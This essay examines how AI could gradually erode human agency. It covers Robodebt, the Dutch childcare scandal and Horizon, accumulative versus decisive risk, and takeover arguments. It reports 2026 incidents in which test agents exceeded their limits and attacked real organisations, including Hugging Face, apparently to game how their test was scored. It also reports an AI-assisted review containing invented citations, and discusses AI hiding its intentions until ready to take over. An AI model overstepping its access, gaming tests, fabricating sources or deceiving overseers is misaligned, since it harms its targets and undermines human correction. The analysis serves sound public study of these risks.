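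Putting the number of ChatGPT users into this formula would not show that lock-in has already happened. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The AI in the model also has no information except its users' beliefs, and the users never talk to one another or work out that it is echoing them. Real AI systems have other sources of information, and real people sometimes check facts. The formula also applies only to questions with a correct answer, so it can't show how a society might become locked into a set of values.

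Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on controversial topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. These simulated people consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that could see everyone's opinions and summarised them. On all four topics, the group converged near one extreme. On one topic, opinions that started out divided ended up clustered at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Qiu and colleagues had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and language models may be swayed more easily than humans.

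The researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured how varied the users' own messages were, focusing on ideas about morality, politics and religion. If the hypothesis is right, variety should fall over time, and fall faster whenever a new version of the model comes out, because that version has learned from more recent human writing.

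The first prediction had mixed results. Variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using the cheaper GPT-3.5. The second prediction did better, since the trend turned downwards at all three version changes in the data. Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users to check that the change wasn't just due to different people joining. Variety in this group fell on all six of their measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

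Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the variety of users' messages dropped. For example, a new version may be better at some tasks, and users who bring it more of those tasks would send less varied messages without having changed their minds. A drop in variety also doesn't show that a whole society could get stuck in a false belief.

An older worry of the same kind is a reason to be cautious about predicting the outcome. Many researchers expected social media feeds to trap users in echo chambers, but experiments have had conflicting results and systematic reviews have not settled the question. AI companies could get a clearer answer for chatbots by giving randomly chosen users different versions of a model and comparing what those users write months later.

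## What harm have automated institutions already done?

Much of the evidence about AI and human judgement comes from experiments and simulations. The effects of public bodies relying on software are better documented, because official inquiries have questioned witnesses and read internal documents about Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the British Post Office's Horizon system. None of the three involved advanced AI. Robodebt used simple division, the Dutch authorities used risk scores, and Horizon was accounting software.

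### Robodebt and the average fortnight

In late 2014, Australia's Department of Human Services began to design an automated way to find people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. Recipients reported their earnings each fortnight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software took a person's annual income from tax office records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to prove that the reports were correct. The department demanded repayment from anyone who did not.

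Take someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefits, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so the software assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. To turn that into a debt, suppose that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. (These benefit rules are invented and simpler than the real ones.)

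| Each fortnight | While working | While on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit the software thinks she was due | – | A$200 |
| Apparent overpayment | – | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,200, although she owes nothing. The software uses the correct yearly income but assigns half of it to months when she had no work. Its mistakes also tend to overstate what people earned while claiming benefits, because people usually claim when their earnings are below their average for the year.

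Her case would not have been unusual. Professor Whiteford, who analysed government data for the royal commission on Robodebt, found that almost no recipients with earnings had a completely stable income, according to ANU Reporter. He explains in Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

Officials could have stopped the scheme before it began. The Department of Social Services had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. But the proposal that a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they prepared the proposal.

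Another chance to stop the scheme came in 2017. Human Services had paused it after heavy public criticism, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was examining it. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The royal commission found that the Ombudsman received the 2014 advice with the false explanation that it concerned a different proposal. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful, and the scheme resumed. The Anti-Corruption Commission cleared four other people of corruption. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because too little of the evidence against them would be admissible in a criminal court.

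Complaints from recipients had little effect. Shortly before Christmas 2016, the government was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ. Community Legal Centres Australia points out that a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, yet the scheme continued, so winning a case did little for the next person with the same problem. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the tribunal publish its important rulings on benefits and that senior officials be told about them.

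Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019. In that time, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Legal pressure ended the scheme. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful, and the government lost a court case later that year. The government stopped relying on averages alone, and in 2020 it agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement and cancelled the debts.

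### The Dutch parents

The Dutch tax office paid parents a childcare allowance and used risk scores to help decide whom to suspect of fraud. According to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020), from 2012 the office regarded parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of the cost themselves. Having two nationalities was also a reason for suspicion.

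Software had a smaller part in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal than in Robodebt. It helped to select people, but laws and officials made parents repay every euro they had ever received, sometimes over a tiny error on a form. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused between 2004 and 2019. The tax office ordered one couple to repay €1,500 a month, more than the wife earned. When they fell behind, penalties raised the bill from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two young daughters into care.

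Other families also lost their children, though the figures differ. One DutchNews article says that social workers removed over 1,600 children. Another from the same month, *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024), says that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families. Neither figure shows how many of the children would have stayed at home without the scandal.

Parliament, ministers and judges could each have intervened. *Blind voor mens en recht* (roughly, "Blind to people and justice"), the 2024 report of the parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service, held all three branches of government responsible. Parliament passed poor laws and failed to fix them. Administrative courts knew the policy was harming people and didn't protect them.

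The Dutch tax office stopped parents' allowances without giving reasons, so a parent who complained had to answer an accusation that nobody had explained. Admitting a mistake didn't help either. In NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023), the National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, says the government applied the word "fraud" to anyone who made a misstep.

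A parliamentary inquiry found in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the following month. In 2024, the committee warned that the laws and habits behind the scandal were still in place and that it could happen again.

### Horizon and the missing money

The Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. Many branches belonged to postmasters, who ran them under contract and had to make up losses in the accounts. But the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs in Horizon sometimes produced shortfalls where no money was missing. Some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, had discovered this before the rollout.

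The Post Office demanded that postmasters pay for these imaginary losses. Between 2000 and 2013 it also used Horizon's data to prosecute people in England and Wales, and public prosecutors did the same in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The inquiry estimates that about 1,000 people were convicted. Some 236 went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Thousands more were suspended, and many of them lost their contracts.

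An innocent postmaster could have good reason to plead guilty. Prosecutors often charged people with both theft and false accounting, and a conviction for theft probably meant prison. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, has little doubt that lawyers advised many of the accused to admit false accounting. These pleas must have made Horizon look more reliable than it was, because an outsider would take them as confirmation that something had been wrong in the branch.

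Postmasters complained about false data almost as soon as the Post Office introduced Horizon, and members of Parliament later took up their case. The Post Office could have stopped the prosecutions at any point, but it "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", although a number of its employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that it was not.

In 2009, postmasters formed a campaign group. About 555 claimants eventually sued together, and in 2019, two decades after the rollout, a judge accepted their main arguments. The Post Office agreed to pay £58 million, most of which went on legal fees.

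The judgments ended the claim that Horizon was reliable, but a later version was still in use when the inquiry published its first volume in July 2025, and Williams had begun to doubt his earlier assumption that this version was much more robust. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that a 2024 law had led to 611 quashed convictions and that claimants had received about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026. Fujitsu had acknowledged a moral obligation to contribute but had paid nothing. In late 2026 the police were focusing on 15 suspects, according to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, and the inquiry had yet to publish its final report.

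### Why the mistakes lasted so long

In each country, the person accused had to prove the institution wrong, usually with less information than the institution had. Robodebt went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who received a notice in 2016 might have to show what she had earned in a particular fortnight six years earlier. Dutch parents often didn't know what they were accused of. A postmaster could recount the cash in the till, but the people who knew about the software bugs worked for Fujitsu and the Post Office.

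Officials also trusted the output more than the person in front of them. Automation bias may explain some of this, especially among junior staff, but it's a poor explanation for what happened higher up, where several people who defended these systems had good reasons to doubt them. Catherine Holmes, the Robodebt commissioner, called averaging "patently unreliable" in the preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), and officials had legal advice to that effect.

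Responsibility was spread so widely that almost everyone could rely on someone else. Human Services ran Robodebt, but Social Services held the legal advice and the tax office supplied the data. The Post Office bought Horizon from Fujitsu. Dutch judges applied parliament's laws, and parliament left the details to the agencies.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe test for structural risk by asking whether the danger would have dropped much if one person had behaved differently. If one Australian official had attached the legal advice to the proposal in 2015, ministers might well have rejected it. The Dutch scandal looks more structural, because some errors in the law remained for almost two decades, and a kinder official would still have had to apply the law.

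Institutions had a financial reason not to look for mistakes. Dutch agencies facing budget cuts had to justify their work with "business cases" that counted money recovered from wrongly paid benefits in their favour. The committee found that this encouraged them to look for more fraud even where none existed. Robodebt was a budget measure, and a false debt brings in as much money as a real one until somebody overturns it. Money recovered was a proxy for fraud prevented, and like the care home's logged hours, it could rise while the people affected became worse off.

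Horizon fits this last explanation less well. The Post Office did collect money that nobody owed, but it had a reason to defend Horizon even without a savings target. Once it had used the system's data to send people to prison, admitting a fault would have put every earlier conviction in doubt.

### Deaths without an attack

The Post Office told the inquiry about 13 people whose families say they killed themselves because of false shortfalls shown by Horizon, its accounting software. Six of the 13 had been postmasters. Sir Wyn Williams, the inquiry's chair, could not definitely establish the cause of each death, partly because he had no medical evidence and no power to decide civil liability, but he considers it a real possibility that the deaths were connected to the shortfalls. At least 59 other people told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide because of Horizon or the Post Office,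 and ten of them had attempted it.

The Robodebt commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. A suicide can have several causes, and an inquiry can't establish what would have happened without the notice. Still, the absence of violence is not a good reason to consider these systems mild.

The word "non-violent" describes the software's part fairly well, since a wrong number in an account hurts nobody by itself. But the state then used its ordinary powers of compulsion on the basis of that number. Courts jailed postmasters, and Dutch authorities took children from their parents. An institution that already has such powers can do a great deal of harm with a very simple program.

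### Would better AI have helped?

A more capable system could have avoided many of these errors. It might have read the woman's payslips, found that her wages stopped after the thirteenth fortnight, and closed the case. Software that compared complaints from thousands of branches might have detected that the apparent losses recurred under the same technical conditions. Accurate checks might also have become cheap enough to remove the temptation to use a yearly average.

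Ignorance was only part of the problem, which weakens this argument. Social Services had legal advice against averaging before Robodebt started, Fujitsu employees knew about false shortfalls before the Horizon rollout, and Dutch courts knew how harsh the repayment rules were. Some people in these institutions already had the information that a better program might have provided.

More capable AI could also have made the remaining mistakes harder to contest. Anyone with a few payslips and a calculator can show what is wrong with income averaging. The same flaw affected many people, so one court case could end the whole scheme. A system that weighs hundreds of details about each person might make a different mistake in each case, and its victims would have much less in common.

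Suppose a department sends out 400,000 debt notices. If a quarter are wrong for the same reason, 100,000 people have the same complaint, and journalists and lawyers will probably hear about it. If a better system gets only 1% wrong, 96,000 of those people are spared. But the other 4,000 have to deal with officials who are used to the system being right, and each may need a separate expert to explain the error.

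Both arguments can be correct, since better AI would probably wrong fewer people but leave each of them in a weaker position. Publishing the rules would help less than it would have with Robodebt, whose method can be stated in one sentence. A language model's inner workings are billions of numbers, and reading them wouldn't tell a claimant why she had lost her benefit.

Modern AI has caused a smaller failure in Australian welfare administration. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review another automated system, one that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. After the department published the review in 2025, Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited nonexistent academic papers. In October, the Associated Press reported that the review had also contained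 an invented quotation from a court judgment in the Robodebt litigation.

Deloitte corrected the review, disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and agreed to refund part of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed. The case is weak evidence of harm to claimants, because there is no sign that anyone lost a payment over a false citation. It raises more concern about oversight, because the department had commissioned the review to find out whether it could trust an automated system. Rudge caught the errors because he knew the field and could look up the sources. A jobseeker who disputes a penalty would need to be able to check the reasons for it just as easily.

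## Can slow harms become permanent, and how do they compare with a sudden takeover?

Many victims of Robodebt and Horizon never recovered what they had lost, but courts in Australia and Britain could still overrule the institutions responsible. Slow harms could ruin humanity's prospects only if people also lost the ability to correct such mistakes.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most accounts of existential catastrophe from AI describe a single overwhelming event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

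The decisive hypothesis holds that catastrophe starts with one superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people at almost everything. The standard example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computers and factories because they help with the task, and each one makes it harder to stop. On the accumulative hypothesis, harms start in many places and make each other worse. For example, automated trading may unsettle markets while fake videos damage trust in the news. Neither would be a disaster alone, but a market crash is harder to handle when the public doesn't believe what the government says about it.

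Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Plans for a universal basic income have fallen short, partly because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. The world economy has split into US-led and China-centred blocs. Personalised propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Criminals hijack household devices such as fridges and use them to attack power grids and communications.

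Society still functions at this point. It then collapses in five steps:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
2. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable.
3. Protests and riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
4. Small faults in AI systems become serious under the strain, and hospitals and communication networks begin to fail.
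5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

This scenario ends in war, but most of the slow damage beforehand is non-violent, and that damage turns what would have been a terrible week into a collapse. Kasirzadeh offers the scenario as an illustration and attaches no probabilities to it. It does draw on real research into cascades, in which one failure overloads other parts of a network and makes them fail too. Sienicki and Sienicki cite some of the same research but point out that it used models of networks. Applying it to a real power grid would require evidence about what depends on what, and which protections would still work.

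Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a crisis in one region can disrupt the rest. This is good evidence that a collapse could spread widely, but weaker evidence that it would last. Economies and supply chains largely recovered from the pandemic, and connections also let unaffected countries send help.

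Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, reserves the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event and excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum". For him, an existential catastrophe is the moment at which humanity failed. But a decisive moment need not be sudden or dramatic. If a long decline passes a point after which nobody can reverse it, that point seems to meet Ord's standard, even if people only recognise it decades later. He and Kasirzadeh therefore disagree partly about what "catastrophe" means.

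The choice of word still affects which problems people take seriously. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru because hers weren't "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, separating the two kinds of concern is a mistake, since surveillance or disinformation could be an early stage of an existential catastrophe. Not every biased algorithm is an existential risk, however, because that depends on whether the harm also makes later harms harder to repair.

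### When repair slows down

A small invented model shows why repair matters so much. Suppose someone could measure the total damage to a society's institutions in points. Each year adds h points of new damage, and a fraction r of the existing damage heals:

damage next year = damage now + h − r × damage now.

Damage stops growing when the amount that heals each year equals the amount added, which happens at h/r. If 4 points of damage are added each year (h = 4) and 10% of the total heals (r = 0.10), damage settles at 40 points. If institutions break down only above 60 points, this society can live with its many problems indefinitely.

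Now suppose r falls to 0.04, perhaps because local newspapers have closed and the officials who knew how to work without the software have retired. New damage still arrives at 4 points a year, so anyone counting only new harms would see no change. But at 40 points, only 1.6 now heal each year, so the total starts to rise towards 100 and passes 60 after ten years.

| New damage each year (h) | Share that heals (r) | Damage settles at |
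|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 40 |
| 4 | 8% | 50 |
| 6 | 10% | 60 |
| 4 | 4% | 100 |

The model can also include a sudden shock, like the cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Before the shock, the societies in the first two rows might have seemed almost equally healthy in daily life. A 15-point shock takes the first from 40 to 55, and it gradually recovers, but the same shock takes the second from 50 to 65, past the breaking point.

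All these numbers are invented, and nobody has a scale for the health of a society's institutions. The model is useful mainly because it separates the claim that AI causes harm from the claim that it weakens a society's ability to recover. AI could cause a lot of harm without weakening recovery, much as Robodebt left the courts able to stop it. The accumulative hypothesis is much more worrying if AI also damages the courts, newspapers, skills and trust that people use to put things right.

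There is little evidence for that second kind of damage. Deloitte's faulty review of an Australian welfare system is one small example. The studies of whether doctors lost their skills had conflicting results. AI could also speed up repair, for instance by helping a claimant find the error in a benefit decision. Nobody has measured the overall effect.

### Would people fight back?

In the model, people don't change their behavior as the damage rises. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks this is the main weakness of gradual scenarios. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that they make society look passive by leaving out the conflict, backlash and reversals that usually accompany a disruptive technology.

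Workers have resisted technology that threatened their jobs before. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than earlier workers did.

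Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, even if it was sound. A forecast about AI could have the opposite effect, because if enough people believed they were about to lose control, they might prevent it. He calls such a sharp social change a "social singularity", and it could come well before AI is capable of what people fear. The widespread worry in the polls of September 2026 makes an early reaction more plausible.

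To add backlash to the model, suppose that for every point of damage above 40, protests and new laws reduce the yearly harm by 0.05 points. With r at 0.04, damage now settles at about 67 instead of 100. Society still passes the breaking point, but after about 15 years instead of ten. If the response is twice as strong, damage settles at about 57 and society never reaches the breaking point. So Jedlička is right that leaving out resistance can change the outcome, but weak resistance only delays the breakdown. Resistance can also cause damage, as the riots do in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

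Jedlička's criticism of the two papers is somewhat too strong. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes unrest and war, and her diagram of accumulating risk allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but think that AI surveillance and automated police could contain it. Neither account includes successful resistance. The Luddites aren't a good example of successful resistance, since Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

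His argument from differences between countries is stronger. The European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions, so AI will probably spread through them at different speeds and in different ways. A worldwide loss of human influence would have to happen under all of these systems. One country that kept control could show the others that it was possible, although it might fall behind them economically, as the stricter countries do in Critch's production web.

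Jedlička doesn't claim that backlash will protect people. A government might crush a revolt and become more secure than before. The gradual scenarios could also unfold for years before unrest broke out with little warning. And he accepts that an AI takeover could happen whatever the public thinks.

### What would make the loss permanent?

Explaining how people lose influence does not show whether they could regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki count the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

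Norwegians had very little say over their country under German occupation in 1943, but they regained their government in 1945. By contrast, people who willingly enter a future with advanced AI might keep some formal and practical influence while losing the skills and institutions they would need to expand it.

To show that a loss is permanent, someone has to explain why every realistic way to recover from it would remain unavailable. A society's failure to recover within 50 years isn't enough, because it might still recover later.

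The model of damage and repair also doesn't explain why harm would become permanent. Its arithmetic allows recovery from any level. If damage had reached 90 and r returned to 0.10, the total would gradually fall back to 40. Damage past the breaking point is permanent only because the example assumes it is. In reality, something would have to block recovery, and general claims that society has become fragile don't explain what that would be.

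Past tyrannies often ended when the ruler died, when soldiers refused to fire or when another country intervened. Automated security forces could replace soldiers who might refuse, and AI systems that run a state needn't grow old. If every major country depended on similar systems, none might be able to help another. Together these changes could make a bad arrangement last far longer than any dictatorship has. It still wouldn't necessarily be permanent, because a system that has to prevent every revolt for centuries has many chances to fail.

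Lost knowledge seems a less convincing barrier. The minister's officials can't run the benefits agency by hand, but their successors could learn from old manuals or an AI tutor. That might take ten painful years, during which people would need another way to receive their payments. The difficulty could stop anyone from ever trying, in which case recovery may not count as a realistic option. Ordinary dependence probably becomes permanent loss most plausibly in this way, with recovery possible but too difficult for anyone to attempt. It would also be very hard to tell whether people were put off by the difficulty or simply content with how things are.

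### Does slow change leave time to adapt?

A slow process gives people more chances to notice it and respond. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely heavily on this point in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe AI as a "normal technology", meaning one like electricity or the internet, and expect its largest economic effects to take decades.

Their reason is that a better AI model changes little by itself. Companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Electric power is their main example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, electricity did little for productivity. The benefits came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

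Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer during testing. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt such software slowly.

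Adoption figures can also overstate how much people depend on AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are two years old, and AI agents have since taken on much longer tasks, but it is still useful to distinguish trying a tool from depending on it.

Robodebt is hard to reconcile with the argument that institutions adopt AI slowly. Officials took it from design to operation in less than a year, because the government expected to save money and no safety regulator held it up. Institutions may adopt AI slowly where mistakes expose them to lawsuits, and much faster where the harm falls on people with little power.

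Slow adoption can also lead to permanent dependence. Electricity took decades to spread, people adapted to it very well, and now no large city could manage without it. That dependence has worked out well, mainly because electricity doesn't make decisions. If AI spread at the same pace, people would have time to build safeguards, but over the same period they could also forget how to do without it.

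Narayanan and Kapoor would partly agree. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that nobody can predict AI's social effects even three to five years ahead, and that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones. They also mention air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. The example shows that institutions are slow to adopt new technology, but also slow to fix problems that everyone can see.

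Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that institutions may not adapt soon enough. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power all became safer as people set standards and created regulators, which shows that adaptation is possible. But institutions can improve every year and still fall behind what they are supposed to control.

### Would a sudden takeover come first?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. If they are right, humanity won't have decades in which to lose its influence gradually.

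They argue that because companies train AI by selecting for behaviour that scores well, a model may behave well but have other goals. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy. People then used their intelligence to invent sweeteners that provide none. Because of instrumental convergence, they argue, a superintelligence with strange goals would have reason to remove people, who use energy and materials and might build a rival.

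Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how an AI would take over, but they think it would succeed, just as a beginner can safely predict that a chess champion will win without being able to predict the moves. They also think people would get only one attempt at controlling such an AI. Engineers can test a weaker AI and correct its faults, but they can't learn from a failure that kills them, and an AI capable of taking over would have reason to behave well until it was ready.

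This argument makes the order of events very important. Suppose gradual disempowerment would take 30 years and the chance of a takeover is the same each year. The probability that no takeover happens first is 74% if that annual chance is 1%, but only 21% if it is 5%. Someone who believes the 5% figure has good reason to worry mainly about takeover, even if they accept everything Kulveit and colleagues say about economies and states. Davidson's rough estimates led him to a similar priority.

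Nobody can calculate the yearly chance, and the book's case for a high one depends on several disputed steps. AI would have to become far more capable than people, probably with help from AI that improves AI. Sienicki and Sienicki note that AI already helps with research in some areas, but that a lack of chips, energy, data or time for experiments could still slow growth. Extinction would also require a way to kill people in very different places, including those who depend little on modern infrastructure. A sufficiently powerful superintelligence might manage that, but assuming it would have so much power means assuming a large part of what the book needs to show.

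Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual idea of superintelligence. They think an AI can't overcome outside limits on its power by redesigning itself, for the same reason that a brilliant new employee can't sign the company's cheques. One of their testable predictions is that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiment in which AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did is some evidence against this, though giving away a few pence may not be against a donor's interests.

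Surveys of experts haven't resolved the disagreement. In 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance which scenarios were likely to be responsible if AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and how likely each was. The scenarios included a takeover by a superintelligence, those in both parts of Christiano's essay, war and misuse. The survey received 75 replies, and its results were published in 2021. The researchers disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own answers.

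That survey was done before ChatGPT, so its results are now historical. A much larger survey in 2023, by the research group AI Impacts, covered 2,778 AI researchers. Many of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The question combined extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't show which outcome the researchers thought was more likely.

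More recent estimates in the news came from individuals. In September 2026, Hinton said on British television that it was "not unreasonable" to put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at over 10%, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had done. The journalist Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that the media assumed the people who build AI know best. He has a point, because training a model gives no one special knowledge of how armies and governments would respond to it. But his complaint is about who sets the terms of the debate, and it doesn't show that the estimate is too high.

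### What the incidents of 2026 showed

By late 2026 there was some direct evidence of AI agents exceeding their limits. During tests of their hacking skills, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of real organisations outside the tests. In the most serious case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI needed about a week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible.

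These incidents make takeover somewhat more credible than when the case for it rested on thought experiments alone. Agents coordinated with one another, got past barriers their developers had trusted, and attacked targets nobody had assigned them. This also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that keeping AI under control doesn't seem particularly hard.

The incidents fell far short of a takeover. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored, which looks more like an extreme form of gaming a test than a bid for lasting power. The developers could still shut the agents down, and nobody died. OpenAI then paused some of its training, so a visible failure led to a correction.

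That correction is encouraging for people who expect society to react to warnings. It is less reassuring about the danger Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because a system planning to take over would try to avoid an early, visible failure. The incidents can't show whether such a system would succeed, since none of these agents appears to have tried.

### How dependence could help a takeover

Slow and sudden failures could both happen, because a slow one could make a sudden takeover easier. It is hard for an AI to seize power stations, banks and ministries from people who know how to run them, but much easier if people have already handed over the controls.

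Sienicki and Sienicki accept that the usual answer to a dangerous AI, switching it off, often works. But people have to recognise the danger in time, find every part of the system causing it, and stop those parts without doing even more harm. Dependence on the system makes the last condition difficult. If a hostile program got into the benefits system in the minister's country, shutting the system down would end the attack but also stop every payment.

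Losing the ability to run a network by hand could make officials slower to stop an AI from seizing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials receive a warning that an AI is trying to seize control of a network, and they expect losses of 400 billion if it succeeds. While people can still run the network by hand, a shutdown costs 5 billion, so it makes sense if the chance that the warning is true exceeds 5/400, or 1.25%. Once nobody can, a shutdown costs 50 billion, and the chance has to exceed 12.5%. Officials who think the chance is 10% would order a shutdown in the first case but wait for more evidence in the second, and an AI that hides its intentions could use that time.

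Officials could decide that losing control would be so terrible that they should act on any warning. Each false alarm would then cost 50 billion, and after two of them officials would probably ignore further warnings.

Dependence could also change what a takeover looks like. People would keep giving Christiano's influence-seeking systems more authority, so the systems wouldn't have to break in anywhere, and violence would come only later, if at all. To observers, the early years would look the same as harmless automation, or as the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

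A failed takeover might also slow the drift into dependence by frightening people into keeping manual controls and human staff. The attack on Hugging Face led one company to pause some of its training. But hospitals, banks and ministries may not respond by keeping people who can work without AI, since they would have to pay them every year.

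## How could gradual failure be detected and prevented?

An institution's financial results can improve while its staff lose influence. onepercentrule's *A Rational Optimist View Of Preventing Agency Decay* gives the example of AES, a power company whose AI agents cut some audits from fourteen days to one hour. Managers can't tell from the time saved whether the auditors still exercise judgement or just approve what the software produces.

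There may also be no event that marks the failure. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), warns that thousands of reasonable decisions to delegate can leave no human really deciding anything. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar concern that people in armies might not notice small losses of control until they have already given up their authority. It suggests looking for trends over long periods.

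The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes a model in which AI advice gives people less reason to learn things for themselves. Each person benefits from the advice, but when people learn less, they also add less to the knowledge everyone shares. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, while very accurate AI leaves them worse off. This result is theoretical, but if it is right, accuracy scores could rise while harm grows.

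### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure the loss of human agency. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of members who can settle a choice if they agree, whatever the others want. It is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

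An invented planning committee that decides by majority vote shows what these measures can detect.

| Committee | Size of a minimal coalition | Minimal coalitions | People only | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Three people, two seats abolished | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Three people, two AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Two people, three AI systems | 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

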